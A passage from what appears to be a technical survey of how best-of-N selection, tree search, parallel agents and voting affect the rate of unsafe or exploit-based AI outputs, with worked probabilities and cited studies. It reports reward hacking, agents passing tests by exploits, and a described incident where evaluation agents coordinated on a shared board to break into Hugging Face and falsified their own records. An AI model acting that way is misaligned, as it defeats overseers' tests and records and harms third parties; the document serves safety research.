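| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | <0.001% |
| Any unsafe candidate among the N, in all three cases | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | >99.9% |

The last row is an upper bound, since the scaffold can't select an unsafe output that the model never produced. A scoring model can rate unsafe outputs lower than safe ones on average and still make the selected output unsafe more often, if the few it overrates get the highest scores.

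### When the score is imperfect

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurements that most later work on this problem starts from. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. They then selected outputs by proxy score and checked what the gold model made of them. As *n*, the number of samples, grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, following

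gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far selection has shifted the outputs from what the model usually produces, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. Because *d* grows slowly, from 2.4 at 1,000 samples to 3.2 at 60,000, the decline can be easy to miss in a small test. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it at 60,000.

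True quality declines only if errors are worse among the highest scores. Random error alone isn't enough. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, and quality is bell-shaped too, higher scores always mean higher quality on average, though quality rises by less than the score does.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They define inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true quality while the score keeps rising. They also prove that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows.

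They state this theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose 5% of outputs in the bottom 90% of the ranking are unsafe, along with 20% of those in the top 1% but below the top 0.1%, and all the others are safe. The rate of unsafe selected outputs falls from 4.7% for one sample to 3.5% for ten, rises to 10.8% for 100, and falls to 7.4% for 1,000. An operator who sees the rate fall over the first few values of N can't assume it will keep falling.

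A better-trained reward model can support more selection. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grew roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is Gao and colleagues' *d*². Since *K* is close to log *N* − 1 for best-of-*N*, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the amount of preference data. All of these results concern average answer quality, which can rise even as rare misbehaviour becomes more common.

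### Filtering before ranking

Some scaffolds put a safety filter in front of the reward model. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a scaffold that draws N outputs, discards any the filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring output that remains, if any. The filter wrongly admits some unsafe outputs, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. The reward model may then score those outputs above safe ones, which they call amplification.

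Their bounds depend on how many outputs of each kind score highly. Let *A*(*t*) be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above *t*, and let *B*(*t*) be the same probability for an unsafe sample. If at least one admitted unsafe output scores above *t* and no admitted safe one does, the scaffold is certain to return an unsafe output. Therefore

P(unsafe selection) ≥ (1 − *A*(*t*))ᴺ − (1 − *A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*))ᴺ

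The first power is the chance that no admitted safe output scores above *t*, and subtracting the other removes the cases where no unsafe one does either. The upper bound reverses the roles. The selection is certain to be safe if an admitted safe output scores above some threshold *s* and no admitted unsafe one does, so

P(unsafe selection) ≤ 1 − [(1 − *B*(*s*))ᴺ − (1 − *A*(*s*) − *B*(*s*))ᴺ]

Both bounds hold for every threshold, so trying several can narrow the range. Suppose 0.1% of samples are safe and score above a threshold, and 1% are unsafe and score above it. With 100 samples, the bounds from that threshold alone put the chance of selecting an unsafe one between 57% and 96%.

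In the simplest case, 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output. Then *A*(*t*) is zero at the highest safe score, and the lower bound becomes 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. This matches the compounding formula's probability of getting at least one such sample in N attempts. The scaffold returns an unsafe output whenever the model produces such a sample, so discarding the other candidates gives no protection.

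The chance of an unsafe selection can approach certainty as N grows, even if some safe outputs score very highly. This happens if there is a threshold, which may rise with N, for which N × *B*, the expected number of admitted unsafe outputs above it, grows without limit while N × *A*, the expected number of safe ones, shrinks to zero. The condition is met, for example, if true quality is bounded and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve that is wider for unsafe outputs than for safe ones. Making unsafe outputs rarer only increases the number of samples needed.

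A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the selected sample will be safe. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which a share ε of samples is unsafe but passes the filter, and the average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero along with ε. Drawing about 3/ε samples still gives a 95% chance of selecting an unsafe one, which is 3,000 samples if ε is 0.1%. If the condition holds for only 5% of prompts, the overall rate of unsafe selections eventually reaches at least 5% as the number of samples grows.

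### Measuring the amplification

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data in which 39% of candidates were safe and admitted, 1% were unsafe but admitted, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The safe candidates had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as widely spread for the unsafe ones. Among runs that returned something, the share in which best-of-N selected an unsafe candidate rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the admitted candidates kept the share near its original level. When the errors had the same spread for safe and unsafe candidates, best-of-N made no unsafe selections with 32 or more samples.

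The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues collected 714 test prompts from three sets of harmful requests and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a separate classifier labelled the admitted responses as safe or unsafe. With Beaver, a reward model trained on human preferences, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% for one sample to 13.4% for 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%.

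| Why the scaffold returned an unsafe response | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe candidate had passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outscored every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (rounded separately) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Both reward models ranked the same responses after the same filter decisions, so the ranking alone explains the difference in their results. Extra samples made it much less likely that only unsafe responses would pass the filter. But when safe and unsafe responses both passed, Beaver chose unsafe ones often enough to more than cancel that benefit. The fall with Skywork doesn't guarantee safety beyond 256 samples, because a larger pool could include rarer unsafe responses that Skywork overrates.

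These percentages leave out requests for which the scaffold returned nothing, so they understate the growth in risk per request. When Wachi and colleagues switched to ShieldGemma as the filter, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. But the share of requests with no response fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, so the chance that a request produced an unsafe response rose from roughly 10% to 15%. The experiment relied on a classifier's labels and used only harmful requests, so its rates don't apply to ordinary agent work.

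An evaluator can estimate the whole curve from one labelled pool for each task. Rank *M* candidates by score, from 1 for the lowest to *M* for the highest, placing any that the filter rejects at the bottom. The candidate at rank *i* is the best of a random selection of N with probability

C(*i* − 1, N − 1)/C(*M*, N)

where C again counts the ways to choose. Adding this up over the admitted unsafe candidates gives the chance of an unsafe selection. If a pool of 256 contains one unsafe candidate and it ranks at the top, best-of-16 selects it 6.25% of the time. If it ranks in the middle, best-of-16 almost never selects it. The any-of-16 probability is 6.25% in both cases.

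### Robot actions and a flawed simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied selection in an agent that acts repeatedly. They used a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A verifier simulated every sequence and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps, and then the process repeated.

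Khattar and colleagues added errors to the verifier's simulation but left the robot's actual environment unchanged. One version added random errors, typically around 10 cm, to the predicted positions of objects. The others made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They tested 60 cases, running ten episodes for each combination of case, error type and number of samples.

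With one sample, 10.3% of episodes contained a safety violation, such as touching a simulated human hand. With 75 samples, the rate fell to 4.5% with a perfect verifier and to an average of 9.1% with the three flawed ones. The flawed verifiers thus achieved only about a fifth of the perfect verifier's safety gain, but they didn't make the robot less safe overall. The share of episodes that completed the task without a violation rose from 43.8% to 47.0% with flawed verifiers and to 49.8% with a perfect one.

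Some tasks looked much worse:

| Cases | Simulated arm | Episodes per figure | Samples | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working near people, hardest level | Responds too strongly | 50 | 30 → 75 | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level | Responds too strongly | 50 | 30 → 50 | 4% → 16% |
| Placing a banana | Responds too weakly | 10 | 5 → 50 | 40% → 80% |

Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and some of the groups they chose overlap. The banana figures are four episodes out of ten and eight out of ten, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if nobody had picked the task for its result. With 18 episodes per case instead of ten, violations near people still rose, from 13% to 20%, but the pattern for obstacles was weaker. In both of these groups, the verifier's predicted reward was lower with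 75 samples than with 30, so neither shows the usual pattern of a rising score and falling quality. The examples are a reason to check individual tasks, but they can't be used to estimate how often selection backfires.

A verifier may predict a violation and still choose the action because its predicted progress is high enough. Ranking safety first would prevent that. But a verifier may also fail to predict the violation, and Khattar and colleagues found that these missed violations increased with the number of samples. They rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong, although the number of decisions barely changed in either case.

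When the errors were in object positions, they could replay the same decisions with different numbers of candidates. They discarded every action with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. Missed violations rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. Part of this rise may come from which decisions they counted. The count leaves out decisions where no action looked safe, and there were 268 of these with five candidates but none with 75.

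### Selecting less greedily

Soft best-of-N picks a candidate by weighted random draw instead of always taking the top scorer. If candidate *i* has score *rᵢ*, the scaffold selects it with probability proportional to exp(λ*rᵢ*). Setting λ to zero gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. Suppose 99 safe candidates score 0 and one unsafe candidate scores 1. Ordinary best-of-N always returns the unsafe one, while soft best-of-N returns it 6.9% of the time if λ is 2 and 97% if λ is 8. A low λ limits the damage from an overrated output, but it also gives up much of the benefit when the scores are right.

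Khalaf and colleagues choose λ with HedgeTune, which needs a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores. It finds the point where further selection stops improving true quality. They tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5%. From about 50 samples onwards, the tuned version achieved around 10% more true reward than best-of-N. HedgeTune relies on a single turning point, so it could settle on the wrong λ when there are two, as in the case above.

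In the robot experiment, soft selection with 75 samples reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 9.5% to 7.2% when it was too strong, and from 9.8% to 8.2% with errors in object positions. Each reduction came from a different sharpness setting, which Khattar and colleagues identified from the same results. An operator who doesn't know what kind of error the verifier makes would probably get smaller reductions.

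Pessimistic sampling limits how far selection can move away from the model's ordinary outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why such a limit helps. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better way of choosing is

*C*/N + ε√N

where *C* is larger if the model rarely produces the outputs that the better method would choose, and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary outputs. More samples make it likelier that a good output is available, which reduces *C*/N. They also reach further into the rare outputs on which the reward model may be badly wrong, which increases ε√N. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth is real in the worst case, and not merely a weakness of the bound.

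Their alternative, pessimistic sampling, gives each output a weight of max(0, (*r* − *c*)/β), where *r* is the output's score, β controls how cautious the method is, and *c* is set so that the weights average 1. The scaffold then draws an output with probability proportional to its weight. For a fixed β, extra samples can't push performance below a guaranteed level. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while pessimistic sampling avoided the fall. However, it often does no better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

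Wachi and colleagues apply the same weights to outputs that have passed a filter, after clipping extreme scores to a range of width *R*, so no weight can exceed 1 + *R*/β. If a share κ of admitted outputs is unsafe, the chance of selecting an unsafe one is therefore at most (1 + *R*/β)κ, however many samples the scaffold draws. Their simulation used *R* = 4, β = 1 and κ = 2.5%, which gives a limit of 12.5%. (Their stated bound is looser here, at about 34%.) The measured rate of unsafe selections stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%, whereas best-of-N had reached 99.96%. With β at 0.02, the rate rose to 15.2%.

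Pessimistic sampling isn't always safer than best-of-N. With the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork tended to rank safe responses highest, so selecting less strongly by its scores made unsafe responses more likely.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this kind of pessimism is too conservative because it discourages selecting any unusual output, good or bad. They instead lower the scores of individual outputs that look unfamiliar. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When it predicts them poorly for a new response, the scaffold subtracts a penalty from that response's score. With 512 samples on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, above the 79.3% that the reward model alone achieved at its best sample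 count.

On BigBench-Hard, a harder and more varied set of problems, the reward model's accuracy fell to 1.7%. Adding the penalty raised it to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response gave 22.1%. Choosing familiar responses can help when the reward model is inaccurate, but it doesn't ensure safety, because if an agent often skips a required check, outputs that skip it will look typical.

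The last remedy changes how the scaffold combines several scores. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) fit the weight of each score on a small sample with known true rewards. They used 200 mathematics problems to calibrate scores from four small language models. When the weakest model generated the answers, the calibrated choice was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the best ordinary best-of-N method and 43.7% for a single answer. When the strongest model generated them, calibration did not improve on best-of-N.

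In the robot experiment's hardest tasks near people, soft selection led to violations in six of 50 episodes with the original weights and two of 50 with recalibrated weights. Recalibration didn't help in all tasks. On the 57 cases that Khattar and colleagues kept out of the fitting, violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4% when the simulated arm was too strong but rose from 3.2% to 5.1% when it was too weak. With errors in object positions, violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2% even on the cases used for fitting. There the fitted weight on the safety score was zero. The fitting maximised a combined reward for safety and progress, so it could discard a noisy safety score if that improved the total.

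### Unsafe outputs that the filter admits

These remedies change how likely the scaffold is to choose each candidate, but none changes which candidates pass the filter. If 5% of admitted outputs are unsafe, a random choice among them is unsafe 5% of the time. Soft and pessimistic selection can keep a misleading score from raising the rate far above 5%, but they can lower it only if the scores happen to favour safe outputs, as Skywork's did. Recalibration and penalties for unfamiliar outputs can improve the ranking, but an unsafe output that looks ordinary and scores well can still be chosen.

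Getting reliably below 5% requires a way to distinguish the unsafe outputs that get through from the safe ones, such as a better filter or a second check that makes different mistakes. Prioritising safety in the same verifier's scoring doesn't help, because an action with no predicted violation already has a perfect safety score.

Sometimes there is no safe candidate to choose. In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, with 256 samples, all the responses that passed the filter were unsafe in 1.6% of cases. The rate was the same for both reward models, because any rule that must choose from those responses will return an unsafe one.

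## Tree search and parallel agents

Best-of-N compares outputs only once they are complete. In a tree search, the scaffold also compares partial attempts, so it can abandon a poor one early and spend the saved calls on a better one. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, did this with agents that use websites. Their scaffold keeps a queue of states, which are the pages the agent has reached and the actions that led there, and repeats four steps:

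1. Take the highest-ranked state from the queue and score it. A language model judges 20 times whether the task is complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0), and the score is the average.
2. Ask the agent's model for 20 suggestions of what to do next, and keep the five most common.
3. Execute each of the five and add the resulting states to the queue, ranked by the score of the state they came from.
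4. Backtrack to whichever state now ranks highest, which may be on another branch.

The search ends when a state scores above a set threshold or when the scaffold has scored 20 states. The agent then follows the path to the best state found. On 910 web tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

### Proposed and executed actions

With five branches at every point and a depth of five, the full tree contains 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 actions. The search is far smaller because it stops when it scores its twentieth state. By then it can have expanded 19 states, generated 380 suggestions and executed 95 actions, and the path it returns has at most five actions. The table gives the chance that at least one of these actions is misbehaviour, assuming independence and the same rate for every action.

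| Actions | Number | 0.01% each | 0.1% each | 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 380 | 3.7% | 31.6% | 97.8% |
| Executed during the search | 95 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 61.5% |
| On the returned path | 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

A scaffold could instead delay executing each action until the resulting state reaches the front of the queue. It would then execute 19 actions rather than 95, and the middle figure would drop from 9.1% to 1.9%.

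Branching can also raise the rate at a single decision. Suppose the model suggests a forbidden shortcut 5% of the time on a certain page. An agent without search takes the shortcut on 5% of visits. With search, a set of twenty suggestions includes the shortcut at least once 64% of the time, and the search executes it whenever it is among the five most common suggestions. A rate measured without search may therefore be much lower than the same model's rate with search.

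### Live and simulated branches

As with separate attempts, which row applies depends on where the actions take effect. In a simulator, or a copy that the scaffold can reset, only the actions on the returned path affect the outside world. On a live website, all 95 executed actions do, because backtracking can't recall a message or refund a payment.

Koh and colleagues ran their searches on private copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services. To backtrack, the scaffold reset the copy and replayed the actions that led to the chosen state. On a live site, the reset would be impossible and the replay could do further harm. If a search explores level by level and replays the path for every candidate, its 95 actions take 250 executions. One first-level action can run 31 times, because it runs once for itself, once for each of its five children and once for each of their 25 children. If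 that action places an unwanted order, the search can place the order 31 times, although replays don't change the chance that it places one at all.

Koh and colleagues warn that real deployments would have to rule out destructive actions, and they suggest building this into the scores. But their model scores a page only after the agent has taken the action that led to it, so the check would have to apply to suggested actions before the agent takes them. They also point out that comparing whole attempts is worse for this purpose, because each attempt has to finish before the scaffold can evaluate it.

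Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, moved the branches into a simulation. In their system, WebDreamer, a language model describes in words what each suggested action would change on the page. A second call scores the descriptions, and the agent executes only the action with the highest score. On 233 tasks, the success rate was 17.6% without search, 23.6% with simulated branches and 26.2% with executed ones. The average number of actions executed per task differed much more:

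| Site | No search | Executed branches | Simulated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified ads | 3.4 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Forum | 5.1 | 13.6 | 5.2 |
| Shopping | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |

Simulation kept about 70% of the gain from search and removed most of the extra actions. (The averages for executed branches are far below 95, which a search reaches only if no state scores well enough to end it early.) The action counts measure only how many chances the agent had to do harm, not how often it misbehaved. A simulated branch can't hurt anyone, but a simulation that misses a side effect can still make a harmful action look like the best choice, as the flawed robot simulators did. WebDreamer's simulations also became less useful when they looked two or three actions ahead, because the model simulated using buttons that wouldn't have been on the page.

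*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method for sites that the scaffold can't reset. The method treats most button clicks and presses of the Enter key as potentially destructive and gives priority to safer actions. After each action, it checks the browser's network traffic. If the browser has sent a request of a kind that normally changes data on the server, the scaffold discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. This check can't prevent the first harmful action, because it runs only after the action has been taken. None of the five earlier tree-search agents in the paper's comparison had special handling for destructive actions. With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a standard web benchmark, but that figure doesn't measure how often the search did harm.

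Some scaffolds create live branches only to save time. In speculative execution, the scaffold runs an action drafted by a fast model before checking whether the draft is right, and discards the result if it isn't. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulated streams of 400 tool calls to estimate the harm this could cause. Running every accepted draft immediately led to 124 wrong actions that couldn't be undone. Holding back calls to any tool labelled as having irreversible side effects led to none, and about 214 drafts per stream could still run early. The rule rules out such actions by design, but only if the labels are right. Holding back only low-confidence drafts reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

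*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which a weak model reads freely but a stronger one reviews its work before anything changes. This protects against unwanted changes, but not against misbehaviour that only involves reading. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra used a secret token to read Slack messages. A rule that lets all reads through would have allowed this, because it changed nothing.

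Isolated copies remove the need to classify actions, as long as their effects stay inside the copy. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) gives every branch its own copy of the files and keeps only the changes made by the first branch to succeed. But this rule can favour exploits if they are quicker than honest work. Suppose each of four branches passes the tests honestly 50% of the time and by an exploit 5% of the time, and exploits always finish first. The scaffold then keeps an exploit 18.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% if it waited for all the branches to finish and picked at random from those that passed. Cheating that starts late in a run, as it usually did in the research tasks Huang, Xu and colleagues studied, would have less of an advantage.

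### When scores steer the search

Tree search uses scores to choose which branches to explore as well as which result to return, so an error in an early score affects everything that follows. Suppose an attempt has ten steps, and each sampled step has a 1% chance of being an exploit that the scoring model overrates. A scaffold samples five candidates for each step and continues from the one with the highest score. If overrated exploits always score highest, the scaffold continues from an exploit whenever it samples one. It samples 50 candidates in all, so its path has a 39.5% chance of containing an exploit.

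Five complete, independent attempts also contain 50 steps, with the same 39.5% chance of at least one exploit. But all five contain an exploit only about once in 125,000 cases, so there is almost always a clean attempt for a more careful final check to select. In the step-by-step search, the scaffold has already dropped the clean branches, so the final check can only reject the result. Keeping old branches for backtracking reduces this problem if something triggers the backtracking.

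Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how such errors accumulate in mathematics problems. Their scoring model rates partial solutions, some of which can still lead to the right answer and some of which can't. The search goes wrong if any hopeless candidate outscores every good one. If the chance of this at level *t* is at least δₜ, whatever happened before, then

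P(still on a good path after *T* levels) ≤ (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δ_T)

The mix of candidates strongly affects how often a search picks a bad one. Suppose that good candidates deserve a score of 2 and hopeless ones 0, and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With one good candidate and nine hopeless ones, a hopeless one gets the top score 33% of the time, and over ten such levels the search picks a hopeless candidate at least once 98% of the time. With nine good candidates and one hopeless one, the hopeless one gets the top score at a given level only 0.1% of the time. When misbehaviour is rare, random scoring errors are therefore less dangerous than scoring that consistently overrates it.

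Keeping several branches at each level helps because the search then loses every good branch only if several errors occur together. But similar branches tend to share errors, so Joo and Klabjan subtract a similarity penalty from the total score of the branches kept. For four branches, the penalty is twice as large when they are identical as when they are completely dissimilar. Their method improved on ordinary score-guided search by 17% to 35% on average, but only for accuracy in mathematics.

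The theorems about best-of-N require independent samples, so they don't settle whether search amplifies a checker's errors more than independent sampling does. Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude tree search. They suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores may amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they don't test this.

Later and neighbouring work offers only indirect evidence:

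- *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that score-guided search beat repeated sampling when samples were few and fell behind as their number grew. The measure was again accuracy.
- *SpecBench* (2026) tracked how far coding agents' test results overstated the real quality of their programs. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in the worst cases the gap often grew.
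- *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) studied searches that build new programs from high-scoring old ones. In the worst run of one scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. On another task, though, best-of-*k* without a filter would also have returned an exploit.
- *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points the other way. A search over agent designs, guided by a numerical grade, produced successive agents that cheated less on 38 coding cases outside the selection tasks.

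None of these results compares how often tree search and independent attempts misbehave at the same cost, so stronger amplification remains a conjecture.

### Searching for rare misbehaviour

Evaluators can use tree search to look for misbehaviour. An agent that misbehaves in one run in 1,000 can easily get through hundreds of ordinary runs without misbehaving. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes exploring the agent's possible runs as a tree, using the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token.

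Their framework, BOA, leaves out runs that are too unlikely. The cutoff has to depend on length, because the probability of any exact text shrinks with every token. A run of *n* tokens is within the budget if its probability is at least

τ(*n*) = ε × *L*ₙ

where *L*ₙ is the average probability of the first *n* tokens, taken over runs at least that long, and ε is a small number that the evaluator chooses. The safety score is then

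*S* = (total probability of safe runs within the budget) / (total probability of all runs within the budget)

The framework can't list every such run, so it searches:

1. It extends the agent's output four tokens at a time, with up to ten alternatives at each point.
2. A language model judges how safe each branch is. If the output is unfinished, BOA samples several short continuations and averages their scores.
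3. It explores widely at first, then concentrates on the branches that look most likely to end badly.
4. When a branch completes a tool call, BOA executes the call in a test environment and starts a new tree from the result.
5. It passes the scores back towards the root, weighting each branch by its probability.

Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts from a safety benchmark. The benchmark normally uses a single run in which the model always takes the most likely next token. On prompts where all four models passed in that single run, Llama 3.1 70B had a mean safety score of 0.88, so BOA found unsafe runs that the single run missed. Across all the prompts, the two best models scored 0.53 and 0.52, but the researchers had deliberately included prompts on which some or all models failed.

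Lin and colleagues argue that search finds unsafe behaviour that sampling misses, but they didn't compare it with repeated sampling. If 12% of runs on a prompt were unsafe, 20 ordinary runs would have a 92% chance of including at least one unsafe run. For most of the models, BOA used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 runs. BOA's advantage should be greatest for much rarer behaviour, which this experiment doesn't isolate.

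The safety score also differs from the share of real runs that would be safe. If a model gives one answer 10% of the time and 900 other answers 0.1% of the time each, *L*ₙ is 1.09%, and with ε at 0.1 the cutoff is 0.109%. That excludes all 900 rarer answers, so the score depends entirely on the answer that the model gives 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues also describe the score in their experiments as the fraction of explored runs that are safe. If they didn't weight that fraction by probability, a search that seeks out unsafe branches would lower it.

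The individual unsafe runs are easier to interpret. Complete runs are mutually exclusive, so the probabilities of the distinct unsafe ones add up to a lower bound on the true rate. Ten such runs with a probability of 0.01% each would mean a true rate of at least 0.1%, even if no ordinary run had gone wrong. The bound holds only if the judge is right and the test environment behaves like the real one. The evaluator also needs the model's token probabilities and an environment where the agent can safely carry out harmful actions.

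### Agents that share what they find

Running many agents in parallel is also a way to explore many branches, but the calculations for separate attempts apply only if the agents are separate. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and these agents were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed one another through a shared internal service and turned it into a message board.

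METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Those 700 were at most a few per cent of the agents that OpenAI launched. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

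A simple model shows why sharing discoveries can greatly increase the number of agents involved. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of discovering an exploit on its own, and that every agent that learns of the exploit uses it. The chance that at least one agent discovers it is 69.9%, whether or not they communicate. If the agents are isolated, 1.2 of them use it on average. If they share discoveries, all 1,200 use it whenever one finds it, for an average of 839. An operator who tracks only the any-of-*k* probability, which is the same in both cases, would miss this difference.

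Communication can also make the discovery itself more likely. METR reports that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. When one agent found a promising way into Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other projects to pursue it. Nobody had designed this, but it resembles a tree search that moves its effort to the best branch.

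The 90% figure doesn't predict how other groups of agents would behave. The agents on the board had found it themselves, often because their tasks were impossible, and METR had no comparison group of similar agents without a board. In Vaid's experiment, seeing a teammate's accepted cheat led most agents to cheat, which is better evidence that sharing itself changes behaviour.

METR's team had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, which were missing a small part of the activity. The agents in the transcripts had also worked on falsifying their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that didn't match what the agent had run. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

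## Self-consistency and majority voting

Majority voting collects several answers and returns the most common one, without needing a scoring model. In self-consistency, the answers are all sampled from one model, while other scaffolds collect one answer from each of several models. Best-of-N and tree search keep whatever scores highest, so one overrated output can be enough to win. Both kinds of voting should protect well against an error that appears in one sample in a hundred, as long as the same error doesn't tend to appear in many samples at once.

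### Outvoting rare errors

Suppose that a scaffold takes an odd number *n* of samples, and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. In the worst case, all the wrong samples give the same answer. The majority is then wrong if more than half of the samples are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

When *p* is small, the first term dominates. With five samples it is about 10*p*³, so at *p* = 1% the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. A chain of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate per step almost always contains an error. If the scaffold takes a vote of five at every step, the chance of any error is about 1%. If *p* is above one half, voting raises the error rate. At *p* = 60%, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

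The benefit of voting depends on where in the chain the votes take place. If each step in a 100-step chain has a 1% error rate, taking a majority of five votes at every step gets the whole chain right 99.9% of the time. A scaffold could instead run five complete chains and vote once at the end, but each chain is free of errors only 37% of the time, and at least three of the five chains are error-free in only 26% of tasks. In the remaining tasks, the final vote may still be right if the wrong chains disagree with one another.

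### The shared-cause floor

Samples aren't independent if something in the situation pushes them all the same way, such as an ambiguous instruction or a working password in plain view. Suppose that *p*, the chance that a single call is wrong, is 90% in 1% of situations and zero in the rest. One call is then wrong 0.90% of the time. A majority of five is wrong in 99% of those situations, or 0.99% of all cases, so the vote uses five times as many calls and does slightly worse.

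Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the general result. Within any one situation the samples are independent, so as their number grows, the share of wrong votes approaches *p*. The majority therefore ends up wrong wherever *p* is above one half and right wherever it is below. Leaving aside situations where *p* is exactly one half,

P(majority wrong) → share of situations in which *p* > ½

This is the shared-cause floor, and extra votes can't lower it. The table compares four agents with nearly the same average error rate.

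| Where the errors occur | One call | 5 votes | 21 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every situation | 1.0% | 0.001% | <0.001% | 0% |
| 20% in 5% of situations | 1.0% | 0.29% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 40% in 2.5% of situations | 1.0% | 0.79% | 0.44% | 0% |
| 90% in 1% of situations | 0.9% | 0.99% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A common summary of this problem is the effective number of voters. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two samples, the share of wrong votes among *n* samples fluctuates as much as it would among

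*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In the table's last row, ρ is 0.90, so five votes are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

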